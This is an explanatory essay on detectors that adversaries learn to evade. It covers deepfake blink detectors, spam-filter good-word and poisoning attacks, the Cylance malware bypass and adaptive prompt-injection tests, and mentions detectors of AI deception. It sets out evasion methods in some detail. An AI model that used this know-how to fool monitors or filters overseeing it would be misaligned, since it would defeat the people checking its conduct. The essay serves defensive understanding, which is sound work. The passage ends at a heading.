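# Detectors That Fail Once the Adversary Knows About Them

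## What a detector is and what an adversary can learn about it

A detector is a rule or trained classifier that scores an item and flags it when the score passes a threshold. Spam filters score emails, malware scanners score files, and newer detectors score essays for signs of AI authorship or the conduct of AI models for signs of deception. The adversary is whoever or whatever gains when a bad item goes unflagged. It may be a spammer, a student, or a process with no intentions, such as a training procedure that happens to favour whatever the detector misses. Evasion means changing an item so that the detector no longer flags it while it still serves the adversary's purpose.

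*Adversarial Classification* (Domingos, 2004) pointed out that nearly all data-mining algorithms assume that the process producing the data does not depend on what the data miner does. This assumption is false in spam, fraud and intrusion detection, where adversaries adapt to the classifier and its performance can fall quickly after deployment.

*In Ictu Oculi* (Li, Chang and Lyu, 2018) proposed detecting deepfakes, videos in which software has replaced one person's face with another's, by looking for missing blinks. People at rest blink about 17 times a minute. The fakes of the time hardly blinked, because the software had learned from photographs, and few people publish photographs of themselves with their eyes shut. Schneier (2018), in *Detecting Fake Videos*, quoted a press account that a few weeks after the draft went online, the team received anonymous emails with links to fakes that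 opened and closed their eyes more normally. Lyu later told Communications of the ACM, in *Outsmarting Deepfake Video*, that this is what usually happens. Once the makers of fakes know a trick, they can fix their models, and researchers have to find another. None of these accounts gives the detector's catch rate before and after the fakes changed.

### Scores, thresholds and error rates

A feature is a measurable property of an item that the detector uses as evidence. For the blink detector, the obvious feature is the number of blinks per minute. A crude version could score each video by how far its blink rate falls below the normal 17, and flag any video that scores above 12. Lowering that threshold to 7 would catch fakes that blink a little, but it would also flag more real people who blink infrequently.

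A detector's true positive rate is the share of bad items it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of innocent items it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, so catching more bad items means flagging more innocent ones. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate over all thresholds. The area under the curve, the AUROC, summarizes the detector's performance as the chance that a random bad item scores higher than a random innocent one. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect.

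AUROC takes in thresholds that nobody would use, such as those at which half of all innocent items would set off an alarm. A detector with a high AUROC can still miss most bad items at the strict threshold that a busy mail server needs. The figure also applies only to the task on which it was measured. Li and colleagues reported 0.99 for their method at telling open eyes from closed ones. For the harder task of telling fake videos from real ones, they wrote only that performance was promising.

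The share of alarms that are correct depends on how common bad items are (the base rate), as well as on the detector's two rates. Suppose 100 of 10,000 items are bad, and a detector has a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%. It flags 95 of the bad items and 99 of the 9,900 innocent ones, so 95 of 194 flags are correct, just under half. If the adversary adapts until the detector catches only 20% of the bad items, the 99 false alarms remain because the innocent items have not changed, and only 20 of 119 flags are correct, about one in six. The number of bad items that get through rises from 5 to 80, but the operator sees only that alarms have fallen from 194 to 119, which could also happen if there were fewer bad items.

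If *b* is the share of items that are bad, *t* the true positive rate and *f* the false positive rate, the share of flags that are right is *bt* / (*bt* + (1 − *b*)*f*). When *b* is very small, even a small *f* can make most flags wrong. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) applies this to a small computer network that writes a million log records a day, about 20 of which belong to real intrusions. Even a detector that catches every intrusion would need a false positive rate near 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be right. At 1 in 1,000, about 2% of them would be right, and Axelsson expected that people would stop checking the alarms by then.

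The easiest response to evasion is to lower the detector's threshold. This catches some of the bad items it had been missing but also raises the false-positive rate, *f*. Where bad items are rare, even a small rise in *f* can make the alarms useless.

### What the adversary can learn

Disclosure is the adversary's learning of a detector's existence, design, parameters or verdicts. It comes in degrees, and published tests differ a great deal in which of them they allow. Roughly from least to most:

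1. The adversary knows that a detector exists. This is a reason to be careful but gives no direction in which to change anything.
2. The adversary knows the type of evidence, for instance that blinking counts. The makers of the improved fakes needed no more than this.
3. The adversary knows the full design: the features, the kind of model and the way its owner trained it, though not the numbers that came out of the training. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, describe how an adversary in this position can collect similar data and train a surrogate, a home-made copy on which to practise.
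4. The adversary can submit chosen items and see the verdicts, which is called query access. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, separate the case in which the system returns scores from the case in which it returns only a final answer. Scores are worth more, since they show whether a change helped even when the verdict stayed the same.
5. The adversary has the exact parameters, and can calculate how the score would move with any small change to the item. Security researchers call this white-box access.
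6. The adversary can train against the detector, which means building its score into the training of whatever produces the items, so that the producer itself comes out making items that pass.

An adversary can have a later degree of knowledge without an earlier one. Anyone with a free email account can send test messages to a spam filter, and so have the fourth degree without the third. An adversary also rarely starts with no knowledge. Biggio and Roli have a category of "zero-knowledge" attacks, but they add that even there the attacker knows what the classifier is for, and so roughly what kind of data it learned from. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) says that in serious tests the adversary should at least know the model's architecture and training algorithm and have query access.

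The sixth degree differs in kind from the others because nobody has to work out an evasion by hand. Optimisation pressure is the general term for repeated selection or training that favours what a detector scores as innocent. In generative adversarial networks, an early technique behind deepfakes, one model makes images, a second classifies them as real or fake, and the first is trained to remove whatever exposed its images as fake.

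According to Goodhart's law, a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people put pressure on it for purposes of control. Radix UK's *Goodhart's Law and the multiple covid cock-ups* traces the law to the economist Charles Goodhart's remarks on monetary targets at a 1975 conference. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes the general failure as optimising a metric past the point where doing so helps. For a detector, the metric is its own score, which separates good items from bad only until something starts selecting for low scores.

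A detector can stop working even if nobody making fakes has heard of it. After using blinking to spot deepfakes, researchers turned to the pulse, which shows in video as tiny changes in skin colour and which deepfakes seemed to lack. Dijkstra (2025), in *Deepfakes now come with a realistic heartbeat, making them harder to unmask*, reports that Peter Eisert and colleagues built a pulse detector, ran it on recent fakes of their own making, and found realistic heartbeats that they had not deliberately added. Better copying had carried over the pulse of the person in the source video along with the facial movements, accidentally removing the evidence the detector relied on.

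An adversary who knows about a detector may still be unable to beat it. Biggio and Roli give the example of a malware detector that runs a program and monitors its behavior. Padding the file with code that never executes has no effect on the verdict, because the detector uses only the program's behavior when it runs. Even when the adversary changes the right feature, the item must remain fit for its purpose. Some features are also hard to fake. The Communications of the ACM article describes a classifier for videos of the Ukrainian president Volodymyr Zelenskyy, which Hany Farid's group at Berkeley built from correlations among 780 facial, gestural and vocal features of genuine footage. A forger who reads the article learns what type of evidence the classifier uses, but still has to reproduce the asymmetry in Zelenskyy's smile and the way he moves his arms, and keep both consistent with his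 voice. Farid's group nonetheless keeps its code private in the hope of slowing forgers down.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

Cryptographers have an old rule against depending on that kind of secrecy. The linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs, in *La cryptographie militaire*, an article of January 1883, listed six conditions for a military cipher. The second is that the system must not require secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without harm. He was referring to the material part of the system, such as its tables, dictionaries and devices, and expressly not to the key, which the correspondents must be able to change at will under the third condition. His reason was that if many officers carry a system that has to stay secret, any engagement that one of them fights in may expose it.

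Kerckhoffs's principle, in its modern form, is that a designer should assume the adversary knows everything except the key. It doesn't require anyone to publish the method. Petitcolas, who put the 1883 text online, notes that designers need only treat the method as public while they create it. So Farid's group can withhold its code without violating the principle, provided the classifier would still work if the code leaked.

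A good modern cipher meets the condition easily because its secret is the key, a short random number unrelated to the message. If the key leaks, the users can generate another, and the old key doesn't help an enemy guess the new one. An enemy who knows the complete algorithm would still have to search through more keys than any computer can try.

A learned classifier usually has no equivalent of a cryptographic key. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) applies Kerckhoffs's principle to machine learning and gives two tests for a fair secret: the defender can easily replace it, and an adversary cannot extract it by querying the system. A classifier's only large secret is its parameters, and these tend to fail both tests. They are learned from data, so retraining on similar data produces a classifier that puts the boundary between good and bad in much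 the same place. This is also why evasions developed against a surrogate often work on the real detector. The parameters tend to fail the second test because each verdict the detector gives reveals a little more about where the boundary is.

Another difference, probably the more basic one, is that a code-breaker has to find one key among an astronomical number, while an evader can use any item that serves their purpose and scores below the threshold, and there may be a great many of those. Some detectors, such as watermarking schemes, do contain an actual key, and the comparison with ciphers is much closer for them.

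### Static and adaptive tests

A static test runs the detector on a fixed set of items that nobody made with the detector in mind. In an adaptive test, an adversary who knows the detector adjusts the items to it. The static test measures how the detector does on average on bad items that people have already collected, but an adversary looks for the exceptions. Carlini and colleagues illustrate this with a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of finding the failure, while an adversary who searches for it may find it quickly. In their view, a defence has to pass static tests, but passing them is very little evidence that it will withstand an adversary. Running well-known attacks at their default settings does not make a test adaptive, because the inventors of those attacks tuned them against earlier defences.

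Defences can do much worse against adaptive attacks than against static ones. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI model reads. Some of the defences that did best against static attacks, which were fixed templates, let as many as 50% of adaptive attacks succeed. The comparison may exaggerate the effect of adaptation, because the static figure comes from 420 cases and the adaptive figure from 40 that the study had picked out as vulnerable. But when Nasr and colleagues retested twelve published defences, they also found that adaptive attacks succeeded more often than static ones.

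An adaptive test can only be as good as its adversary. If one team fails to beat a detector, a more patient or better informed team may still succeed. Carlini and colleagues therefore ask every evaluation to state a threat model, meaning the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities, and to grant full knowledge of the system where possible. A defence that survives white-box attack should also survive an adversary who knows less, but surviving the weaker adversary does not show that it would survive white-box attack. Many tests grant less than full knowledge. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), the non-adaptive attacker knows nothing of the defence. The adaptive attacker knows the defence's inputs, prompts and decision rules but not its weights, and may query the defended system for up to ten rounds. Surviving those ten rounds does not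 show how a defence would do after a thousand.

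## Spam filters and words the sender can choose

*A Plan for Spam* (Graham, 2002) describes how the programmer Paul Graham spent about six months writing rules to recognize spam by its features, such as subject lines in capitals. Simple rules worked well at first. A rule that looked for the word "click" caught 79.7% of the spam he had collected and flagged only 1.2% of his legitimate mail. But the last few percent of spam were hard to catch, and stricter rules flagged more legitimate mail. Graham then wrote a program that counted words instead. It missed fewer than 5 spams in 1,000 and flagged none of his legitimate mail.

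Researchers had published similar filters in 1998, and by the mid-2000s the method was the most popular way of filtering spam.

### From word counts to a verdict

A naive Bayes filter starts with two collections of mail, one spam and one innocent. Graham had about 4,000 messages in each. The filter counts how often each word occurs in each collection. If a word occurs 200 times in the spam and 20 times in the innocent mail, it is ten times as common in spam, so seeing it in a new message multiplies the odds of spam by ten.

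By Bayes' rule, the odds for a whole message are

The filter calculates the odds that a message is spam given its words, P(spam | words) / P(innocent | words), by multiplying the prior odds, P(spam) / P(innocent), by the ratio P(word | spam) / P(word | innocent) for every word in the message.

The filter is "naive" because multiplying the ratios like this treats the words as independent of each other within each pile. They aren't, since a message that mentions mortgages is more likely to mention interest rates. Graham conceded this in *Plan for Spam FAQ* but said the method works pretty well in practice.

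Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Each word then has a weight, log [P(word | spam) / P(word | innocent)], which is positive if the word is more common in spam and negative if it is more common in innocent mail. The word in the example has a weight of +2.3 (using natural logarithms). The filter adds up the weights and flags the message if the total exceeds a threshold.

Graham added his own assumption that spam and innocent mail were equally likely to begin with, and he counted every occurrence in innocent mail twice to reduce false positives. He also capped the weights at about 4.6 in either direction and used only the fifteen words with the most extreme weights. In one borderline spam, "madam", "promotion" and "republic" contributed +4.6 each, while "shortest" and "mandatory" contributed −3.0 each. The fifteen words together gave a 90.27% probability of spam, just above his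 90% threshold.

A few more words like "shortest" would have got that message through, and a spammer can add them on purpose. If a filter blocks anything above 0 and a message scores +4, adding eight innocent words at −0.5 each brings the total to 0, and the message is delivered with its sales pitch intact. The spammer can't easily remove the words that raise the score, because the pitch has to stay, but can add as many innocent words as the message will hold.

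A spam filter could ignore innocent words altogether. This would make it a simple monotonic classifier, meaning that adding material to an email could never lower its spam score. But innocent words also keep the filter from blocking an ordinary email that happens to contain a suspicious term.

Graham wrote that anyone who proposes a spam filter has to say how well spammers could get past it if they knew exactly how it worked. His answer was to give each user a filter trained on that user's own mail. Neutral words would not help a spammer, because they would not be among the fifteen words the filter counted. Strongly innocent words would help, but they differ from one recipient to the next, and Graham thought spammers could not find out what they were. The programming language Lisp came up so often in his own mail that its name worked as a kind of password. This is close to Kerckhoffs's principle,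 since the method is public and each user's table of word weights is secret.

Spam could get past a filter by chance, even when the sender didn't know which words would help. In *Better Bayesian Filtering*, Graham (2003) reported that 4 of about 1,750 spams got through in a month, two of them because they happened to use words that were common in his real mail. He added that spammers had not yet made a serious effort to fool statistical filters.

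### Good word attacks

Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, measured how many added words it would take. They trained two filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled before May 2004, and tested them on 10,000 messages that other users received in the first week of that month. One was a naive Bayes filter. The other was a maximum entropy filter, also known as logistic regression, which adds up word weights in the same way but sets them all jointly, so as to separate spam from innocent mail as well as possible. With both filters set to a false positive rate of 10%, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam. (The 10% is high partly because users had mislabelled some of the mail.)

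Adding random dictionary words backfired because spammers had already been padding their messages with them, so the average dictionary word counted slightly against a message. Common English words worked, but in most cases the spammer would have needed more than 1,000 of them. Words that were common in public text such as news articles but rare in spam worked much better, and the spammer could find them without access to the filter. A spammer who could also send test messages and see whether the filter blocked them needed even fewer words. The table gives Lowd and Meek's estimates, based on the words' weights, of how many added words would get half of the blocked spam through.

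| What the spammer could do | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Study public text only | 112 words | 149 words |
| Send about 3,000 to 4,000 test messages | 59 words | 20 words |
| Send about 60,000 to 70,000 test messages | 29 words | 9 words |

The maximum entropy filter was more accurate on ordinary mail but easier for a spammer with query access to beat. Its weights were more extreme, so adding its single most innocent word could move the median blocked spam 63% of the way to the threshold, compared with 13% for naive Bayes. When Lowd and Meek trained a version with smaller weights, the attacks needed 60% to 100% more words, but it was still easier to beat than naive Bayes, and shrinking the weights further would have reduced accuracy. They also briefly tried a false positive rate of 5% and found the filters more vulnerable, which makes sense because a higher threshold leaves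 spam with less distance to cover.

These results don't quite refute Graham, because Lowd and Meek trained one filter for everybody. Few users had labelled enough mail for a personal one. The results do suggest that many people share a good deal of innocent vocabulary, and that a spammer can guess it from public text. But a personal filter protects only one account, which may not justify the testing needed to beat it. Lowd and Meek point out that sending 100,000 test messages is reasonable to get 10 million spams delivered, but that even 10,000 may be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts.

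Frequent retraining was the only defence Lowd and Meek found effective. They let the spammer add up to 100 words per message, chosen with the help of test messages. The naive Bayes filter then blocked 63% to 87% less spam, depending on the word list, and the maximum entropy filter blocked over 99% less. After being retrained with examples of the doctored spam, both filters blocked about as much spam in fresh messages as they had before the attack, because the added words no longer made a message look legitimate. The experiment shows that a filter can recover from an attack it has seen, but Lowd and Meek do not report drawing up new word lists against the retrained filters. They "assume (and hope!)" that the filter can adapt faster than the spammer.

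### A game between filter and spammer

Retraining adapts a filter only after spammers have changed their messages. *Adversarial Classification*, by Nilesh Dalvi, Pedro Domingos and three colleagues, tried to predict those changes by modeling spam filtering as a game between the filter's owner and the spammer. The owner gains from each correct verdict, loses a little from each missed spam and loses much more from each innocent message blocked. The spammer gains from each spam delivered and loses something with each change to a message.

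The spammer's best response to a naive Bayes filter is the cheapest set of changes that brings the message's score down to the threshold. If changing feature *i* costs *Wᵢ* and lowers the score by *dᵢ*, and the score starts *g* above the threshold, the spammer minimises the sum of the *Wᵢ* subject to the sum of the *dᵢ* being at least *g*. The spammer makes the changes only if they cost less than a delivered spam is worth. In the toy example, *g* is 4 and each added word lowers the score by 0.5, so the spammer needs eight words. At 1 unit per word, they cost 8 units in total, so the spammer adds them if a delivered message is worth 20 units but not if it is worth 5.

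The adjusted filter assumes that the spammer has done this calculation. When a message *x′* arrives, the filter asks which original spams would have had *x′* as their cheapest disguise, and adds up their probabilities:

P(*x′* | spam, after tampering) = the sum of P(*x* | spam) over every *x* that the spammer would turn into *x′*.

The sum includes *x′* if the spammer would have sent it unchanged. A message with just enough innocent words to pass is therefore suspicious, because many spams would look like it once disguised. The adjustment can also clear innocent mail. If a message looks like spam but would have been easy to disguise, a spammer would probably have disguised it, so the sender is probably innocent.

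Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues tested this on 481 spams and 2,412 innocent messages from a linguistics mailing list. A delivered spam was worth 20 units to the spammer, and the penalty for blocking an innocent message was ten times the penalty for missing a spam. The ordinary filter missed 94 of the untouched spams and had 2 false positives. When the spammer could add words at one unit each, the ordinary filter missed all 481 spams, while the adjusted filter missed 93 and had no false positives. When the spammer replaced words with synonyms instead, the ordinary filter missed 408 and the adjusted one missed 164.

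These results assume that each side knows the other's costs and gains, and that the spammer knows the filter's word probabilities but believes the filter's owner is unaware of any tampering. According to the study, such complete knowledge is unlikely in practice, though each side could probably make a rough guess. Lowd and Meek called the assumptions unrealistic, including the one that the spammer doesn't know about the adjustment. Li and Vorobeychik (2018), in *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains*, describe the work as covering only the first two steps of the game, because the spammer responds to the original filter and never to the adjusted one. The figure of 93 therefore reflects a spammer who adapted to the original filter, but it is close to a static result for the adjusted filter.

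Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues simulated more rounds, in which the spammer learned a new naive Bayes model from the latest filter's verdicts. The adjusted filter did better than plain naive Bayes in every round, but its performance kept alternating between two levels. Spammers used the best innocent words until these became signs of spam, dropped them until they looked innocent again, and then used them again.

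Li and Vorobeychik assumed that the owner chooses a filter first and the spammer then responds to it. In one of their methods, the owner generates messages that evade the current filter, adds them to the training data, retrains, and repeats until no new evasions are found. They showed that if this process converges, it minimises an upper bound on the filter's losses to the modelled adversary. The method still requires a model of what the spammer can change and how undesirable each change would be to the spammer, although it tolerated some errors in that model in their experiments.

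### Poisoning the training data

Retraining also gives the adversary another way in, because spammers write much of the mail on which the filter trains. In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed what this could do to SpamBayes, a free filter built partly on Graham's ideas and downloaded over 700,000 times. Their adversary sent messages full of ordinary words. The recipient correctly labelled them as spam, and the next round of training made ordinary words count as evidence of spam. With such messages making up 1% of a training set of 10,000, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. At that point most users would be better off without it, and switching it off lets all the spam in. (The 1% understates the effort, since these messages were huge. At 2% of the messages, they contained over six times as many words as the rest of the training set.)

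A targeted version of the attack aimed to keep one particular email, such as a competitor's bid for a contract, from reaching its recipient. An adversary who guessed 30% of the words in the email could change its classification 60% of the time, though this took 300 attack messages against an inbox of 5,000.

Nelson and colleagues also tested a defence that measures how training on each new message would affect the filter's accuracy and rejects messages that would reduce it too much. In a small experiment, it rejected every bulk attack message and no ordinary spam. It failed against the targeted attack because training on those messages does no visible harm until the targeted email arrives.

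### Newer filters, same weakness

Filters built on neural networks can take word order and context into account, but researchers have beaten them by similar means. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (Hotoğlu, Sen and Can, 2025) reviews one attack that changed a few characters per message and cut a neural filter's accuracy from 99% to 40% on a standard set of emails. Older filters may handle misspellings better. Graham argued that a misspelled spam word soon becomes stronger evidence than the correct spelling, because no innocent sender uses it. In line with this, Hotoğlu and colleagues cite a study of naive Bayes and a related type of filter in which disguising words had little effect, while adding or substituting words did serious damage.

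In *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection*, Tang and Li (2025) trained spam filters based on GPT-2 and BERT, two early language models. They added innocent words chosen with a much simpler filter, and found that the language models were susceptible too, so the spammer needed no access to the filter under attack. But the GPT-2 and BERT filters read only the first 32 tokens (words or pieces of words) of each message, so words inserted near the top may have worked partly by pushing the sales pitch past that limit.

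### Spam filtering in 2025 and 2026

Large mail services no longer rely only on a message's words. Google says that Gmail combines machine-learning models with the reputation of any links, opens some attachments in an isolated virtual machine, and holds back fewer than 0.05% of messages for closer analysis. It also takes part in a scheme for authenticating senders. Writing for Google in *Email scams surge over the holiday*, Wen (2024) reported that a new language model trained on spam, phishing and malware was blocking 20% more spam than before and reviewing 1,000 times as many user reports each day. Microsoft (2026) describes removing malicious messages after delivery as an increasingly important backstop. By its own count, its Defender product made an average of 96% of these removals from February to April 2026 in mailboxes that also had another company's add-on. This percentage doesn't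 account for malicious messages that went undetected.

Google and Microsoft report very high overall performance for their filters. Google's *Email that keeps your private information safe* says that Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, including nearly 10 million spam emails a minute. At 99.9%, about 10,000 a minute would still get through. Campus Technology's *Email Security Transparency Dashboard Added to Office 365 Defender* (2025) reports that Microsoft puts Defender's miss rate for malicious email at 0.003% and its rate of wrongly blocking clean email at 0.001%.

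Independent tests also find high catch rates. *VBSpam email security comparative review* (Răileanu and Luca, 2026) reports a May 2026 test by the testing organisation Virus Bulletin, which sent 97,781 spam emails and 1,177 legitimate ones through eleven filters. Nine commercial products caught between 99.4% and 99.99% of the spam and blocked none of the legitimate emails, although one blocked two newsletters. Vendors could keep their results private, and half did, so the published scores may be flattering.

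The open-source filter Rspamd caught 68% of the spam and wrongly blocked 3.3% of the legitimate mail. Its commercial version caught 93%. The test did not separate the effect of openness from differences in data, configuration or additional components, so it does not show that Rspamd did poorly because spammers could read its code.

In a parallel test, Virus Bulletin's *VB ESA* (2026) found that Microsoft 365's basic filter, without Defender, stopped 25,502 of 25,610 spam messages, or 99.58%, and blocked 5 of 376 legitimate ones. Virus Bulletin used the filter only as a baseline for testing add-ons and warned against drawing conclusions about its general effectiveness.

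Both tests used live spam, so they include whatever adaptations spammers had already made to filters in general, but they don't show how a product would do against someone who had studied that specific product. Most of the messages came from Project Honey Pot, which collects spam through decoy addresses, and those addresses receive mostly mass mail.

The examples that Răileanu and Luca singled out as hard to catch were more carefully made. One phishing email arrived as a genuine notification from Jira, a widely used work-tracking service, so it passed the authentication checks. Another came from what was probably a hijacked business account, with the harmful link inside an attached document. The senders had found features that today's filters treat as signs of legitimate email, much as earlier spammers had found innocent words.

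### Why beaten filters remained useful

Spam is still being sent in bulk, judging by Google's figure of 10 million messages a minute, although Graham expected good filters to end it. By his figures, at most 15 in a million recipients responded to a spam, compared with 3,000 in a million for a mailed catalogue, and spam was profitable only because sending it cost almost nothing. He thought spammers would give up if filters cut the response rate further.

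But he was right that spammers have to tone down their sales pitch to get past a filter, so the filter does some good even when the message arrives. He predicted that spam would shrink to a line of neutral text and a link, because any more of a pitch would give it away. One of the four spams that got past his filter in that month of 2002–3 was such a message. He reasoned that its response rate must be low, or all spammers would have been sending messages like it.

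To profit much from a trick that beats the filter, a spammer also has to use it on thousands or millions of people, some of whom will report it. The owner can then retrain the filter and, on some services, remove copies from inboxes. Missing the early copies is tolerable because a single unwanted advertisement does little harm. Graham thought losing a legitimate email was about ten times as bad for most users as receiving a spam.

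An email meant to infect one company's network may go to only a few people, so defenders have few reports to learn from. Missing a single copy can be enough to let the infection in.

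## Malware detectors and files that can change without changing what they do

Unlike spam, which has to keep some of its sales pitch readable, malware only has to make a computer do something, and many different files can make a computer do the same thing. A detector therefore has to judge what a program would do from something easier to inspect, such as its raw bytes, measurements of the file, or the results of a trial run.

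### Byte signatures

The oldest scanners look for signatures, which Vice's *Researchers Easily Trick Cylance's AI-Based Antivirus Into Thinking Malware Is 'Goodware'* (2019) describes as strings of code or data unique to a piece of malware. An analyst searches a captured sample for a sequence of bytes that harmless programs do not contain, then adds it to a list that the vendor sends to customers. The scanner flags any file that contains a listed sequence. This method rarely flags a harmless file, and it identifies which malware is present, but it can't detect malware until somebody has caught a copy.

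A malware file's bytes can change freely as long as the program still does its job. There are usually many ways to write the same operation, and some steps can go in any order. Polymorphic malware makes such changes automatically each time it copies itself. Typically it encrypts its main code under a new key in every copy. This leaves only a short decryption routine for a signature to match, and that routine can vary too. Packers, which compress or encrypt a finished program, hide the contents of malware in a similar way. A scanner can respond by letting the file decrypt itself inside a simulated computer and then searching the memory, or by treating packing as a clue that the file is malicious.

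Much smaller changes may be enough. Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) remarks in passing that more than half of security products missed a copy of Mimikatz, a well-known hacking tool, after a one-byte change. Microsoft describes a common pattern in which attackers test each new version offline against antivirus products, adjust it until it passes, and then release it. Vendors add a signature afterwards, too late to protect the first victims.

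### Learned features of the file

A learned detector can flag malware without an exact match to a known file. In *EMBER2024*, Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) turned each file into a list of up to 2,568 numbers describing its size, how often each byte value occurs, how random its contents look, whether certain strings appear, what its headers contain, and what errors occur when a standard tool reads it. They trained an ensemble of decision trees on 2.6 million files, half of them malicious. The detector flags a file if the trees' combined score is high enough. Changing a few bytes barely changes most of the numbers, so a new variant of a known family still tends to look like malware.

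The test files had first appeared one to twelve weeks after the training data ended. The detector caught 94.48% of the malicious ones at a false positive rate of 1%, with an AUROC of about 0.997. (Joyce and colleagues note that many uses need a false positive rate below 0.1%.)

They also collected a "challenge" set of 6,315 malicious files. None of the roughly 70 antivirus products on VirusTotal, a website that scans uploaded files, flagged these at first, but at least five unrelated products did a month or more later. Against these files the AUROC fell to 0.954, which means the detector ranked an innocent file above a malicious one about fifteen times as often as it did on the ordinary test set. The area under the precision-recall curve fell from 0.997 to 0.572. Part of that fall is unrelated to evasion, because precision depends on how common malware is, and malware made up half of the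 ordinary test set but only 2% of the one that included the challenge files.

The detector scored 0.899 on the same measure when tested on malware from 75 families missing from its training data, although that malware made up less than 1% of the files in the test. So it handled new families much better than the challenge files, which had already evaded other products. Nobody had adapted those files to this detector, and the set can't include the most successful malware, because a file that no product ever flags is labeled benign in the data.

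### The Cylance case

In July 2019 Adi Ashkenazy and Shahar Zini of Skylight Cyber, a Sydney security firm, published a study of CylancePROTECT, a learned malware detector. Its maker, which BlackBerry had just bought for $1.4 billion, marketed its antivirus on the strength of its AI. The detector scored each file from −1 (most malicious) to +1 (most benign). Skylight Cyber found that text from a particular online game counted so heavily as evidence that a file was benign that it could outweigh everything else in the file.

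This was a good word attack in which one set of words worked on almost any malware. Skylight Cyber reported that it worked on all ten of the most common malware programs of May 2019 and on close to 90% of another 384 malicious files. Vice reported about 84% for the 384 files, and gave the average score as −0.92 before the change and +0.63 after it. The CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) says that Cylance's own tests found a success rate of 50%, and that an attacker would need little effort either way.

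The bias probably came from an attempt to reduce false positives. Cylance had put the game on a list of exceptions, and Ashkenazy thought the detector had been flagging games by mistake. Ryan Permeh, Cylance's chief scientist, told Vice that a model learns the attributes of good files and that "it's entirely possible that we overestimated the goodness of that".

BlackBerry Cylance first confirmed that attackers could bypass its anti-malware component. Three days after the disclosure, it denied that the bypass was universal, saying it defeated one component in certain circumstances (BlackBerry Cylance, 2019). The company added checks against tampering with features, changed the model to detect when some features carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. The CERT Coordination Center expected these changes to stop the published bypass, but thought that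 the remaining features "almost certainly provide adequate freedom for tampering".

In September BlackBerry Cylance's *Bypass Remediation Independently Validated* (2019) reported that the updated product had blocked every modified file when SE Labs, a testing firm the company had asked to check the fix, tried the same techniques and some others. The announcement doesn't give the number of files. A day later Skylight Cyber wrote that the bypass still worked on the home edition and that Skylight had been unable to check the business edition.

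Skylight Cyber had simply bought the product. A detector that runs on customers' computers must include its parameters, so anyone willing to take the software apart can get white-box access. This is the situation Kerckhoffs described, in which the enemy eventually captures the equipment.

### Behaviour when the program runs

Watching a program run shows more directly what it does. Microsoft's *Detonating a bad rabbit* (2017) describes how the company automatically runs new suspect files in a sandbox, an isolated machine. The sandbox records the files they create or delete, the settings they change, the other processes they interfere with and the network connections they make. Classifiers then use this record along with features of the file itself. Encrypting or packing the file doesn't help the attacker much, because the program has to decrypt or unpack itself to run.

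A program can also vary much of its behaviour and still reach the same end. In *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification* (2018), Incer, Theodorides and colleagues examined which features of an existing detector an attacker could easily change. These included the network addresses a program contacts and the names of the markers that some malware leaves to avoid infecting a machine twice. Behaviour closer to the malware's purpose is harder to change. Ransomware, for example, has to read and write most of the files on a disk, because its operators make their money by encrypting them.

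A sandbox also records only one run. Malware may do nothing suspicious until a certain date, or unless it is running on a machine that looks like its real target. Behavioural evidence is useful only if the product acts on it. When Skylight Cyber ran its modified files on machines protected by Cylance, the product did not stop them.

Attackers can now train a model against a whole security product. Tom's Hardware's *AI malware can now evade Microsoft Defender* (2025) reports that Kyle Avery of the security firm Outflank spent three months and about $1,500 training an open language model to write malware that Microsoft Defender for Endpoint would miss. The model succeeded about 8% of the time. If its attempts were independent, it would need 12 or 13 on average to evade Defender once, which is not many for an attacker who can test in private.

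### Cohen's argument that no detector is perfect

Better evidence can't remove every detection error. Fred Cohen, who gave the first formal account of computer viruses, defined a virus as a program that can infect other programs by modifying them to include a possibly evolved copy of itself. A detector that never erred would have to decide correctly, for every program, whether it infects others, and *Cure of Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1984) showed that this is impossible.

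No detector can correctly classify every program as a virus or not a virus. Suppose a detector *D* could. A virus writer could then write a program *P* that contains *D* and runs it on *P* itself. If *D* classifies *P* as a virus, *P* does nothing, so *D* has flagged a program that never infects anything. If *D* classifies *P* as not a virus, *P* infects other programs, so *D* has missed a virus.

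Virus detection is undecidable. Selcuk, Orhan and Batur review similar results for related tasks, including recognising that a program is unpacking itself and finding behaviour that waits for a trigger. 3OHA's *Two impossibility results in computer virology* (2024) pairs Cohen's result with another, that there are viruses that no error-free detector can detect. Cohen's argument instead constructs a different program to defeat each detector.

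The proof doesn't establish how often a detector must be wrong, and *P* is hardly typical malware. A detector can still recognise every virus on a fixed list. It can also avoid ever missing a virus if it is allowed false alarms. The simplest way is to flag every program, though it would be more useful to flag only those it can't prove harmless. *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* (Evans, 2017) concludes that defenders should aim for methods that work well in practice even if nothing can work in theory. Every detector in use already misses some viruses and raises some false alarms, so the more pressing question is how easily an attacker can cause either error.

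### Changing a feature vector and changing a working program

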